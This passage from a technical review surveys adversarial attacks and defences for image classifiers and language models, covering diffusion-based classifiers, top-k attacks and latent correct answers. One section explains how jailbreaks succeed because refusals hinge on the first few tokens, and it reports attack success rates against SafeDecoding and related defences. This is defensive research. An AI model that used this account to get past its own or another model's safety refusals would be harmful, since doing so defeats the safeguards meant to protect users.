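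Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, found two further weaknesses in earlier tests. Attacks on a random defence usually average the gradient over many random runs, but the gradients from different runs can conflict, so their average may not be a useful direction for the attack. Their attack concentrates on the runs that are easiest to defeat. They also point out that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If a random defence is right on an attacked image 90% of the time, ten submissions have a 65% chance of producing at least one error. Wang et al. report that their attack is effective within 10 to 30 steps, and they question whether diffusion purification is reliable. *DiffBreak*, a 2025 paper, concludes that diffusion purification collapses once an evaluation takes randomness and resubmission into account.

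This doesn't prove that RDC would fail too. The 73.24% with averaged cleaning shows that the diffusion classifier's robustness doesn't come only from purification, and its gradients vary far less between runs than DiffPure's. But its cleaning step is random, so resubmission is a risk for it as well. The 75.67% is best read as an upper limit, which nobody outside the original group has yet tried to lower.

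*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports similar accuracy for a classifier built from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator. Without additional training, the classifier correctly labeled 79.52% of CIFAR-10 images under an $L_\infty$ version of AutoAttack. This is evidence of robustness only if the attack used gradients computed through the diffusion classifier. Images made to fool another network would test only whether the attack transfers, and transferred attacks are much easier to resist.

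#### Narrowing the candidate classes

RDC scores every class, so its coverage is always 100%, but it is slow. The basic version needs one run of the diffusion model for each class at each noise level and took 9.86 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues reduced RDC's time to 1.43 seconds with a diffusion model that predicts the noise for all ten classes together, but this model required extra training.

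*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), by most of the same group, presents a method that needs less computation. They noticed that comparisons between classes were unreliable largely because each class was scored with different random noise. Using the same noisy images for every class made the differences between their scores much steadier, and eight noise levels were then enough on CIFAR-10.

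For datasets with many classes, they added a sift-and-refine search, which quickly discards most classes and does the remaining work on a small subset. Together, these changes reduced the computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The subset is a candidate list meant to save computation, but it comes from the diffusion model itself, so it adds no second source of evidence.

The same paper proves limits on how far an attacker can change the predictions of a modified diffusion classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's certified accuracy was 70.7% for an $L_2$ limit of 0.5, and no future attack within that limit can reduce that figure. The proof doesn't support the 75.67% figure, because an attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an $L_2$ size of about 1.74, well outside the proven limit.

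None of these papers tried the obvious experiment of letting a diffusion model choose between the top three classes from an adversarially trained network. Scoring three classes instead of ten would cut the basic version's running time by about 70%, but coverage would no longer be 100%, which would allow top-k attacks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) belongs to a line of work that uses diffusion models during training instead, which avoids running them on every input.

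### Cost, clean accuracy and strength of testing

The break-even calculation for MAARS works for any method that raises accuracy on attacked inputs but lowers it on clean ones. The last column below gives the share of inputs that must be under attack before each method improves average accuracy. RDC's baseline is the best adversarially trained network on the same 512 images, and each other method's baseline is the model it reranks or replaces.

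| Method | Change on clean inputs | Change under attack | Attack aimed at the selector | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAARS with BERT, AddSent | −9.2 F1 | +20.3 F1 | No | 31% |
| EMD-Corr, Adversarial Patch | −1.20 points | +4.39 points | No | 21% |
| DeepFace-EMD with ArcFace, TALFW | +0.12 points | +3.15 points | No | None |
| RDC | −3.51 points | +4.77 points | Yes, by its designers | 42% |

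DeepFace-EMD is the only one of the four that didn't lower accuracy on clean inputs. It is also the only one that combines the new evidence with the base model's score, which probably explains part of the difference. The reranking took about 5 milliseconds per photograph, including the first stage. MAARS also takes little computation, since it only runs a tagger on the question and at most a few sentences.

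RDC has the highest break-even share and takes by far the most computation to run, but it was also tested against the strongest attacker. A successful attack on the selector in MAARS or EMD-Corr would raise that method's break-even share, because the gain under attack would shrink while the loss on clean inputs stayed the same. The 31% for MAARS is therefore a minimum, and it applies only to attackers who add distractors like those in AddSent. DeepFace-EMD loses nothing on clean inputs, so reranking would stop being worthwhile only if an attack on its selector turned the gain under attack into a loss.

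## Correct answers below the top choice in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit and a probability, as an image classifier does for its classes. Choosing the next token is therefore a classification problem with many classes (about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 models), and the correct token can rank second or third. Greedy decoding always takes the top token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it sometimes takes a lower-ranked one.

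Most answers are longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the question and the tokens already written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The most probable answer doesn't have to begin with the most probable token. Suppose a model is naming a city and gives "Saint" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "Boston" 0.3. After "Saint", the most probable token is "Paul", at 0.4, so "Saint Paul" has a probability of 0.20. After "Boston", the model stops with a probability of 0.9, so "Boston" has a probability of 0.27. Greedy decoding still answers "Saint Paul", because it picks the most probable token at each step.

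A language model ranks every possible next token at each step, but it doesn't rank whole answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token sequences. MAARS avoided this problem because its answers had to be spans of a given passage. Without a passage, researchers either look only at the first token or sample many answers and use those as the candidate list.

### Correct tokens in the top five

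Mistakes that models make without an attack give a baseline for how often the correct answer still ranks near the top. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, asked models short factual questions and recorded the highest-ranked tokens. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the top $k$ tokens. They report that Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% at $k=1$ and 57.9% at $k=5$ on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

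The paper's appendix gives lower top-five figures for the same model and dataset: 48.3% for questions about the most popular subjects, 42.4% for the middle group and 36.9% for the least popular. No average of these could equal the higher top-five figure of 57.9%, so the appendix figures are safer to use. Even the lowest is more than twice the rank-one score.

Part of the gap comes from the prompt, which included an instruction to answer "unsure" when uncertain. When "unsure" ranks first, the correct token can rank second at best. More than half of Llama-3-8B's responses on DBpedia were uninformative, a category that includes "unsure" and empty answers.

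Hits@k is also easy to satisfy. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer, so "the" would count for "Netherlands". A model can also score a hit by guessing. If it recognized only that a question was about a novelist's language, its top five might be English, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and one of these would often be correct. With 20 equally plausible answers, five guesses include the correct one 25% of the time.

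Tao and colleagues argue that Hits@k measures real knowledge because the gap appears in several subject areas and because the measure ranks models differently from accuracy. Neither point rules out guessing. A better control would check how often the same five tokens match the answer to a different question of the same type. In their own results for questions about the most popular books, with $k=100$, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8% and the much larger Llama-3-70B scored 44.2%. This is hard to explain as knowledge, because the larger model seems unlikely to have learned less about famous books.

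One procedure for recovering correct answers from the top $k$ predictions deletes "unsure", stop words and very short tokens, adds the highest-ranked remaining token to the prompt and lets the model continue. On the most popular DBpedia questions, this raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 9.8% to 13.6%. Llama-3-70B gained the most, from 11.2% to 23.0%. The procedure's developers offer it as a way to measure hidden knowledge and don't recommend deploying it. Llama-3-8B's 13.6% is far below its top-five score of 48.3%, presumably because many top-five hits were not real answers and the highest-ranked remaining token was often wrong.

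### Answers that rank first but never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used whole answers as candidates, which avoids partial matches. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they:

1. generated one greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more;
2. added the correct answer if it was missing;
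3. had a language model mark each answer right or wrong;
4. scored every answer, and calculated the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

Some of the scores came from the model's output, such as $P(a \mid q)$ or the probability of the token "True" when the model was prompted to judge whether an answer was correct. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The probe ranked answers better than every output-based score for every model and type of question, by a relative 40% on average.

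One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost zero. "Volvo Buses" didn't appear in any of 1,000 samples. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, with a score of 0.465, and "Volvo" second, with 0.080.

On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though no sample had contained it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the answer a probability below 1%. The probe is a separately trained classifier, and it could rank these answers first only after the researchers had supplied them. The models' own output probabilities did not rank them first. Guessing is a weaker explanation here than for Hits@k, because a random ordering would put the correct answer ahead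 of ten wrong ones only one time in eleven, and 1,000 samples on a hard question probably contain far more than ten wrong answers.

The same experiment measures how much a selector could gain when it must choose from the sampled answers alone.

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Highest $P(a \mid q)$ | 22.3% |
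| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Perfect selector | 44.3% |

Coverage is 44.3%, so by the formula for final accuracy, a selector breaks even when it is right on 48% of covered questions. The probe was right on about 53%, so it helped, but it achieved only about a ninth of the improvement a perfect selector would. Picking out the right answer was much harder than getting it into the list. Adding the missing correct answers brought coverage to 100% but raised the probe's accuracy only to 32.0%.

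### A readable answer with a losing margin

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined models at the moment before they produce the first token of an answer. They treat two things as separate: whether the correct token is readable in the intermediate layers, and whether it has a positive margin at the output. (They compute the margin over tokens that contain a letter or digit, which leaves out punctuation and spaces.)

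Their definition of readable includes a control for guessing, which Hits@k lacks. The correct token must outscore every decoy in the intermediate layers. There are up to eight decoys, each the first token of the answer to another question of the same type. For a question about someone's birthplace, the decoys come from other people's birthplaces, so recognising that the answer is a city doesn't help. With eight decoys, the correct token would be readable by chance 11% of the time.

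Researchers tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each and looked at the failures, where another token ranked above the correct one.

| Method of reading the intermediate layers | Share of failures with a readable answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own output step, applied early | 23–42% |
| The same, after a correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
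| Probe trained on random labels (control) | 10–15% |

The correct token was readable in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of failures, well above chance. The three methods often identified different failures, and all three found the answer readable in only 10–16% of them. A selector that relied on one method would miss many answers that another could find.

The second part of the study concerns the margin. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final internal state $h$ and a fixed vector for that token. If $u$ is that vector for the correct token, scaled to length 1, then $h \cdot u$ measures how strongly the state supports the answer. Ruscio and Thompson replaced $h$ with

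$$h' = h + (T - h \cdot u)\,u$$

where $T$ is the median support on questions that the model got right. This put the correct token first in 83–92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% after a random change of the same size. The edit requires the correct answer in advance, so it can't serve as a selector. It shows only that more support for the answer would usually have been enough to change the first token.

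The researchers paired failures that had similar margins, one with the correct answer readable in the middle layers and one without. The edit worked less often on the readable failures in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. A correct answer that is readable in the middle layers is therefore not necessarily close to being the top choice at the output.

With the edit applied during generation, Llama-3.1-8B produced the correct first token in 84.6% of failures but a correct full answer in only 38.0%. Different answers can share a first token, as "New York" and "New Orleans" do, and the model chooses the remaining tokens without the edit.

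Rewording a prompt can sometimes turn a wrong answer into a correct one. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, then copied the model's internal state partway through the network from the successful format into the failing one. This recovered the first token of the correct answer in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a different question. This method, too, depends on knowing which format gave the right answer.

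### Restricting a model to the allowed answers

Multiple-choice questions make the candidate list explicit, since the answer must be one of a few letters. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, disturbed such questions with irregular spacing, for example an extra space after "Answer:". They then subtracted a penalty $\gamma$ from the probability of every token outside a set $A$ of allowed answers:

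$$\tilde{p}_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } i \in A \\ p_i - \gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Token Constraint Decoding (TCD) subtracts a penalty from the probability of each token outside an allowed set. It then divides the results by a temperature, adds them up over the decoding steps and outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose a line break, which is outside the set, has a probability of 0.60, while "B" and "C", which are inside it, have 0.15 and 0.10. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the line break to 0.10, so TCD outputs "B". With a penalty of 1, no token outside the set can score higher than one inside it.

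The tests covered four small models, three from the Llama family and Gemma3 1B, on three sets of questions. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the extra spacing cut Llama3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.08% to 34.31%. TCD, together with a prompt that stated which tokens were allowed, raised it to 56.09%. Gemma3 1B fell from 42.99% to 0% and recovered to just over 40%. With the spacing, Gemma3 1B also scored 0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and on the harder MMLU-Pro. Using both fixes raised those scores to 39.02% and 14.65%.

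The model's 0% accuracy on CommonsenseQA almost certainly means that it was writing something other than a letter, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. If it had merely lost track of the right option, it would have scored about 20%, the same as random guessing. Gemma3 1B's accuracy also rose most sharply at the largest penalty, as one would expect if a non-answer had most of the probability.

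Unlike the selectors in the previous sections, TCD removes tokens that could never be correct but, at any one step, leaves the allowed letters in their original order. If a disturbance put "C" above the correct "B", TCD would output "C". Removing non-answers was also not always enough, since TCD without the improved prompt helped only marginally on MMLU.

These disturbances resemble typing errors more than attacks. Nobody searched for the spacing that would do the most damage to each question. An attacker who did could try to reorder the letters, which TCD would not correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits answers that map directly to known tokens and may work less well for longer or open-ended ones.

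### Refusals below the top choice

Most optimised attacks on language models target safety training. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, so the correct answer is a refusal. In *SafeDecoding* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues observed that when a jailbreak succeeds, tokens that could begin a refusal often still rank near the top. In their example, an attack on Vicuna-7B made "Sure" by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" remained among the leading candidates.

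They take this as a sign that the model has some awareness of the jailbreak. That claim is stronger than the example supports, because "I" and "As" also begin many ordinary replies. Distinguishing awareness from an ordinary opening would require a comparison with the top tokens for harmless requests.

SafeDecoding uses a second model, the expert, to decide which candidate to raise:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. This copy is the expert.
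2. At each step, take the top $k$ tokens from both models and keep those on both lists, increasing $k$ until at least five remain.
3. Give each remaining token $x$ a new score, where $p$ is its probability under the original model and $p'$ its probability under the expert:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

4. Choose from these scores for the first two tokens, then return to normal decoding.

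Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, which makes the score $3p' - 2p$. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.90 under the original model and 0.10 under the expert, its score is −1.5. If "I" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.80, its score is 2.32, and the reply begins with "I". The probabilities hardly change when the two models give similar ones, as they usually do on harmless requests. When they differ, the expert's probabilities effectively determine the choice, because a high probability under the original model lowers a token's score. The original model mainly supplies the list of candidate tokens.

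The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each of six published attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama 2 | Llama 2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Template | 40% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

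SafeDecoding added 7% to Vicuna's running time and 3% to Llama 2's. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness marked out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2.

This approach suits refusals because they begin with the same few words whatever the request, so the expert only has to learn when to refuse. Correct answers to factual questions have no standard opening, so a second model would have to know the fact.

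None of the six attacks was designed to defeat SafeDecoding. Xu and colleagues expect such attacks to appear and suggest randomly varying $\alpha$ and the number of protected tokens. Later tests were less favourable even without such attacks. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) describes a newer attack whose success rate SafeDecoding reduced from 77% to 60% on Llama-2-7B and from 76% to 35.5% on Llama-3-8B. *SafeInt* (2025) reports a larger loss of helpfulness on Vicuna, whose MT-Bench score fell from 5.21 to 4.84, a drop of about 7% compared with the 1% originally reported.

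Random sampling can also produce a non-refusal when the model's top choice is to refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) sampled from seven models at a temperature of 2.0, which makes lower-ranked tokens more likely. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding, at least one of ten samples was a coherent reply that didn't refuse. Their method first decodes a few tokens greedily. If the reply starts like a refusal, the system completes and returns it; otherwise it discards those tokens and samples as usual. This raised the share of refusals preserved from 91.9% to 98.3%. The method relies on the top choice being right, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks that change that choice.

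### How early tokens steer the rest of the answer

SafeDecoding can work by changing only two tokens because the beginning of a reply strongly affects what follows. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) call current safety training shallow because models refuse mainly through openings such as "I cannot", and a reply that starts with "Sure" is likely to continue with harmful content. A selector that acts after the wrong opening has to counteract that opening's effect on the rest of the reply.

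A response can also open correctly and then fail. With SafeDecoding, 31 of 250 responses began with a refusal but later complied. The success rates in the table can miss such cases, because the test counts an attack as failed if the reply contains a standard refusal phrase. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the harm of each reply from 1 (none) to 5. Vicuna with SafeDecoding averaged between 1.08 and 1.44 under the six attacks, which suggests that most of the refusals were genuine.

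Wang, Zhu and Cheng also point out that SafeDecoding keeps only tokens that rank high in both models, so a refusal token with a very low probability in the original model can drop out of the list. No value of $\alpha$ can then bring it back. Their method uses a much smaller expert model, trained to break off a harmful answer even after it has begun, and compares its predictions with the original model's throughout the reply. It chooses from tokens on both models' lists while the two mostly agree, and switches to tokens on either list when they often disagree, so that the expert's refusal is always available.

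Other recent defences also monitor the whole reply. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses no expert and checks the model's internal states for signs of a jailbreak during generation. *SafeSpec* (2026) attaches a small classifier to the model, then goes back and rewrites any passage the classifier marks as unsafe. On Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before answering, jailbreaks succeeded 7% of the time on average with SafeSpec, and the system wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests.

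## Attacks that push the correct class out of the candidate list

A top-1 attack succeeds once the correct class is no longer ranked first. If the correct class stays near the top, that may be due to the network, or only because the attacker had no reason to push it lower. Attacks that target the whole candidate list can distinguish these explanations. They nearly always succeed on undefended networks, with perturbations only a few times larger than a top-1 attack needs. There is much less evidence about adversarially trained networks.

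### What a top-k attack has to achieve

An untargeted top-k attack succeeds when at least $k$ wrong classes outscore the correct one. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest logit among the wrong classes, the condition is

$$z_{(k)}(x') > z_y(x')$$

With $k=1$, this is a negative margin. In the cat example from the first section, the attack ended with logits of 4.6 for "dog", 4.4 for "cat" and 1.1 for "fox". That is a successful top-1 attack, but a top-2 attack would also have to get "fox" above "cat", and "fox" is 3.3 below it.

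In a targeted top-k attack, the attacker also chooses which classes fill the list. The strictest version is the ordered attack, where the first $k$ labels must be a chosen sequence $t_1, \dots, t_k$ that leaves out the correct class:

$$z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > \dots > z_{t_k} > z_j \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

Every successful ordered attack also removes the correct class from the candidate list. A failed ordered attack may remove it too, so the success rate of ordered attacks is a lower bound on how often removal is possible.

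A perturbation that pushes the correct class out of the top five has also pushed it out of the top four, so the smallest sufficient perturbation can't shrink as $k$ grows. It may not grow much either. Suppose the logits change linearly with the pixels, the classes' gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, and the $k$ leading wrong classes have equal logits. If one of them can catch the correct class with an $L_2$ change of size $d$, the smallest change that lets all $k$ catch it is

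$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{2k}{k+1}}$$

The required perturbation is $1.29d$ for five classes and $1.35d$ for ten, and never exceeds $1.42d$, because the attacker can close all the gaps at once by lowering the correct class's logit. In a real network, the lower-ranked classes start further behind, which increases the required perturbation, and shared features can increase or decrease it.

### Geometry-inspired perturbations

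kFool, the top-k extension of DeepFool by Tursynbek and colleagues, moves the image in a direction that brings it closer to the $k$ nearest class boundaries together. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18, its perturbations for $k=5$ averaged 0.61% of the image's own $L_2$ size, compared with 0.24% for DeepFool, so attacking the top five cost about 2.5 times as much as attacking the first place. FGSM needed 0.95% just to change the first choice on 90% of images.

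The 2.5 is probably too high, because kFool doesn't find the smallest perturbation. In a separate comparison, a top-k version of the CW attack averaged 0.22% and kFool 0.43%, and both removed the original class from the top five on more than 99.8% of images. (CW took 33 seconds per image and kFool 0.68.)

Tursynbek and colleagues also built universal perturbations, each a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. They computed the patterns for $k=3$ on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and tested them on 40,000 others.

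| Network | Original class not first | Original class not in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.9% | 67.2% |
| VGG-16 | 82.3% | 73.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 91.5% | 85.5% |

When a top-3 pattern changed the network's first choice, it usually removed the original class from the top three as well. An ordinary universal perturbation, which is designed only to change the first choice, removed the original class from the top three nearly as often as the top-3 patterns did (66.0%, 68.8% and 80.3%). The top-3 patterns were much less effective on networks other than the one they were made on, removing the original class from the top three on 15% to 42% of images.

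### Pushing the correct class to last place

Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the interest class rank (ICR), which for an untargeted attack is the correct class's rank after the attack. An attack on an image succeeds at every $k$ below the ICR, so there is no need to test each list length separately. FR@K is the share of images with an ICR above $K$.

Their attack uses a normalised version of cross-entropy, the relative cross-entropy (RCE) loss. It takes the usual loss for the correct class and subtracts the average loss over all $C$ classes:

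$$L_{\text{RCE}} = -\log p_y + \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \log p_c = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c z_c - z_y$$

The softmax denominators cancel, which leaves the second form, the average logit minus the correct class's logit. Raising this loss lowers the correct class's logit and raises all the wrong classes' logits equally, including the runner-up's. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 3 and 0, each step of size 2 lowers the correct class's logit by 1.33 and raises the other two by 0.67. The correct class is third after three steps, compared with four for cross-entropy.

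On the undefended ResNet-50, with the same $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255, RCE left the correct class at an average rank of 1000.00, compared with 753 for cross-entropy. The correct class was therefore last or within a few places of last on all 1,000 images, so coverage under RCE was zero for any list short enough to be useful. Both losses changed the first choice on every image, so their top-1 success rates were equal.

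A selector that always picked the last-ranked class would recover these images, but it would fail if the attacker stopped slightly earlier. Random noise raised the correct class only to an average rank of 201 after RCE and 71 after cross-entropy, still far too low for any short candidate list.

Zhang and colleagues also found that repeated FGSM steps, if run for long enough, fool other networks more often than a single step does. Earlier work had found the opposite, and because repeated steps fool the attacked network more reliably, many researchers had concluded that stronger attacks transfer less well. Zhang and colleagues found that the repeated attack's smaller perturbations explain at least part of its early disadvantage. The choice of loss matters more when rank is the measure. The table shows results for images built on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, and its last two columns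 add three standard techniques for improving transfer.

| Loss | Top-1 success | Average rank | Top-1 success, with techniques | Average rank, with techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 76.5% | 15 | 98.1% | 78 |
| Cross-entropy | 75.4% | 34 | 99.3% | 221 |
| RCE | 75.8% | 72 | 99.2% | 483 |

Top-1 success hardly changes down each column, while the average rank of the correct class rises roughly fivefold. Stronger attacks do transfer better when measured by average rank. An attacker with no access to the target network can therefore push the correct class far down its candidate list, although the average rank doesn't show how often that class stays in the list at $k=5$. Under the plain RCE attack, the correct class still ranked first for about a quarter of the images.

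### Coverage when the attacker sees only scores

The attacks described so far need the gradients of some network. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only the target model's output probabilities for all classes, which it collects by submitting altered images. The attack can be untargeted, or the attacker can choose the set of $k$ labels but not their order.

They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that an undefended ResNet-50 classified correctly. Subtracting each success rate from 100% gives coverage against an attacker who aims at exactly that list length, here with 30,000 queries per image:

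| $L_2$ limit | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 25.2% | 32.2% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

These limits are small, since an $L_2$ change of 1 spread evenly over a photograph of this size moves each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. At that limit, a perfect selector with four candidates could raise accuracy from 12.1% to 38.7%. Doubling the limit removes nearly all of the protection the list gives. An attacker with a limit of 2 removes the correct class from the top four more often (92.6%) than an attacker with a limit of 1 removes it from first place (87.9%).

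Part of the protection from a longer candidate list only delays the attack. At a limit of 2, coverage after 1,000 queries was 49.6% for one candidate and 87.6% for four, but the four-candidate figure fell to 7.4% after 30,000 queries. A service that restricts queries might therefore benefit from a longer list, at least against this kind of attacker.

The attack's quality matters as much as the limit. Reza and colleagues adapted Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, to longer lists as a baseline. With a limit of 1 and 30,000 queries, it left coverage at 70.0% for $k=4$, almost twice the 38.7% left by the better attack. Testing with Square Attack alone would therefore have overstated the list's protection. The 38.7% may also be too high, since an attacker with gradients should do better still.

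Forcing a chosen set of labels into the top k is harder than removing the correct one. At a limit of 2 and 30,000 queries, the targeted version filled the top four with the chosen labels on 15.7% of images. Success also depends on which labels the attacker chooses. On a 20-class task in which each image had two correct labels, the attack replaced both on 83% of images when the targets were the highest-scoring wrong classes, and on 53% when the targets were random ($L_2$ limit of 4, 40,000 queries).

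### Ordered attacks

Zhang and Wu (2020) introduced ordered top-k attacks with two methods. One extends the CW attack to several targets. The other, adversarial distillation, pushes the network's probabilities towards a designed distribution that ranks the targets in the required order. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) replaced the losses in both methods with a direct search for the nearest internal features that produce the required order.

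They argue that order matters because an implausible list can expose an attack. Their example is a program that rates cancer risk from mammograms. If an attacker replaced a patient's correct rating of "very high risk" with the list "moderate, low, minimal", the ranking would still look sensible to a doctor. A selector could not recover the correct rating from this list, since every candidate is wrong and none looks out of place.

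The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen targets, often unlike the image. The results for an undefended DenseNet-121 allow the fairest comparison across list lengths. Perturbation sizes are $L_2$ norms averaged over the successful attacks.

| Length of ordered list | Success, 30 steps | Size, 30 steps | Success, 270 steps | Size, 270 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1.26 | n/a | n/a |
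| 5 | 92.8% | 2.28 | 99.3% | 1.49 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 5.24 | 99.6% | 2.85 |
| 15 | 90.7% | 6.97 | n/a | n/a |

With 30 attack steps, controlling five places took a perturbation 1.8 times as large as controlling one, and controlling ten took one 4.2 times as large. Success was higher for ten places than for five because Paniagua and colleagues used a larger learning rate for longer lists, which also changed the images more. With 270 steps, the perturbations for five and ten places shrank by more than a third, so the 4.2-fold difference is partly due to stopping the attack at 30 steps. Even the perturbation for 15 places, if spread evenly, would change each pixel value by less than five brightness levels.

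A failed attack does not show that the candidate list is safe. On ResNet-50 with 60 steps and ten targets, the extended CW attack never succeeded and adversarial distillation succeeded on 10.0% of images, while QuadAttacK succeeded on 99.8%. QuadAttacK's success rate fell to 25.5% at 20 targets, but this does not establish a limit for ResNet-50, particularly as the attack reached 91.8% on DenseNet-121 with the same 60 steps. RisingAttacK, presented at ICML 2025, continues this line of work.

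### The price on undefended networks

Going from $k=1$ to $k=5$ multiplied the size of the perturbation by about 2.5 with kFool and 1.8 with QuadAttacK. The targeted attack of Reza and colleagues first finds an image that meets its goal, then shrinks the perturbation. In that first image, the perturbation had a median $L_2$ size of 9.8 for one target and 17.1 for five, a similar ratio of 1.7. Finding the image also took about three times as many queries with five targets.

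For a list of ten, the evidence comes only from ordered attacks with random targets, which are harder than removing one class, so the factor of four is probably too high for a plain removal attack. None of these ratios is exact, because no attack is certain to have found the smallest perturbation at either list length. They agree well enough to conclude that a list of five forces the attacker to use a perturbation only two or three times as large. Undefended networks fail under perturbations far below the usual limits, so an attacker can normally make this increase and stay within those limits.

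DeepFool's 100% top-5 coverage on CIFAR-10 was therefore a result of where DeepFool stops, and a modestly larger perturbation could undo it.

### Adversarially trained networks

Tursynbek and colleagues ran kFool with $k=5$ on ImageNet networks trained to resist top-1 PGD at several strengths. With this training, top-k perturbations had to be larger to succeed, which is encouraging because the training included no top-k attacks. But the paper plots perturbation sizes only for $k=5$, so the result can't show whether the top-5 list adds protection beyond what the network's top prediction already has.

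The published figures for Yan's adversarially trained ResNet-18 give a rough range for its top-2 coverage under the strongest top-2 attack. PGD-20 left the correct class in the top two on 71.71% of images, so coverage under the strongest attack can be at most 71.71%. It also can't fall below the network's true robust accuracy, because any perturbation that removes the correct class from the top two also removes it from first place. The 100-step attack showed that robust accuracy is at most 44.72%. If the true value is close to that, coverage is between about 45% and 72%.

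A perfect selector would gain between 0 and 27 points from the second candidate. The gain would be zero if the attack also pushed the correct class out of second place on every image where it had lost first place. The true value is probably above zero, because PGD had already put some pressure on second place. But the RCE results show how much further the correct class can fall when an attack raises the scores of all the other classes.

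An untargeted top-2 attack on the same network, with the same limit of 8/255, would settle this by measuring how often the correct class stays in the list, and it would be easy to run. Until someone runs it, the 71.71% measures only how well a two-candidate list holds up when the attacker isn't trying to remove the correct class from it.

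## Tests in which the attacker knows about the rescoring step

A base model followed by a selector is still a classifier, because it takes an image and returns one class. If $L_k(x)$ is the candidate list for image $x$ and $s$ is the selector, the whole system computes

$$F(x) = s\big(x, L_k(x)\big)$$

An attacker who knows about the selector looks for a small change that makes $F$ wrong, whether or not the base model is wrong too. The attack succeeds if the selector returns a wrong candidate, even when the correct class is still in the list or still ranked first. Attacks on the base model therefore can't measure how robust $F$ is, though this doesn't prove that $F$ is as weak as its base model.

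### "If attacked, answer with the second choice"

One very simple selector relies on a detector for altered inputs. The system gives the base model's second choice if the detector flags the input, and its first choice otherwise. With a perfect detector, this rule would recover nearly every correct answer after a DeepFool attack, which usually just swaps the top two labels.

| Rank of the correct class | Detector silent | Detector raises an alarm |
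|---|---|---|
| First | Right | Wrong |
| Second | Wrong | Right |
| Third or lower | Wrong | Wrong |

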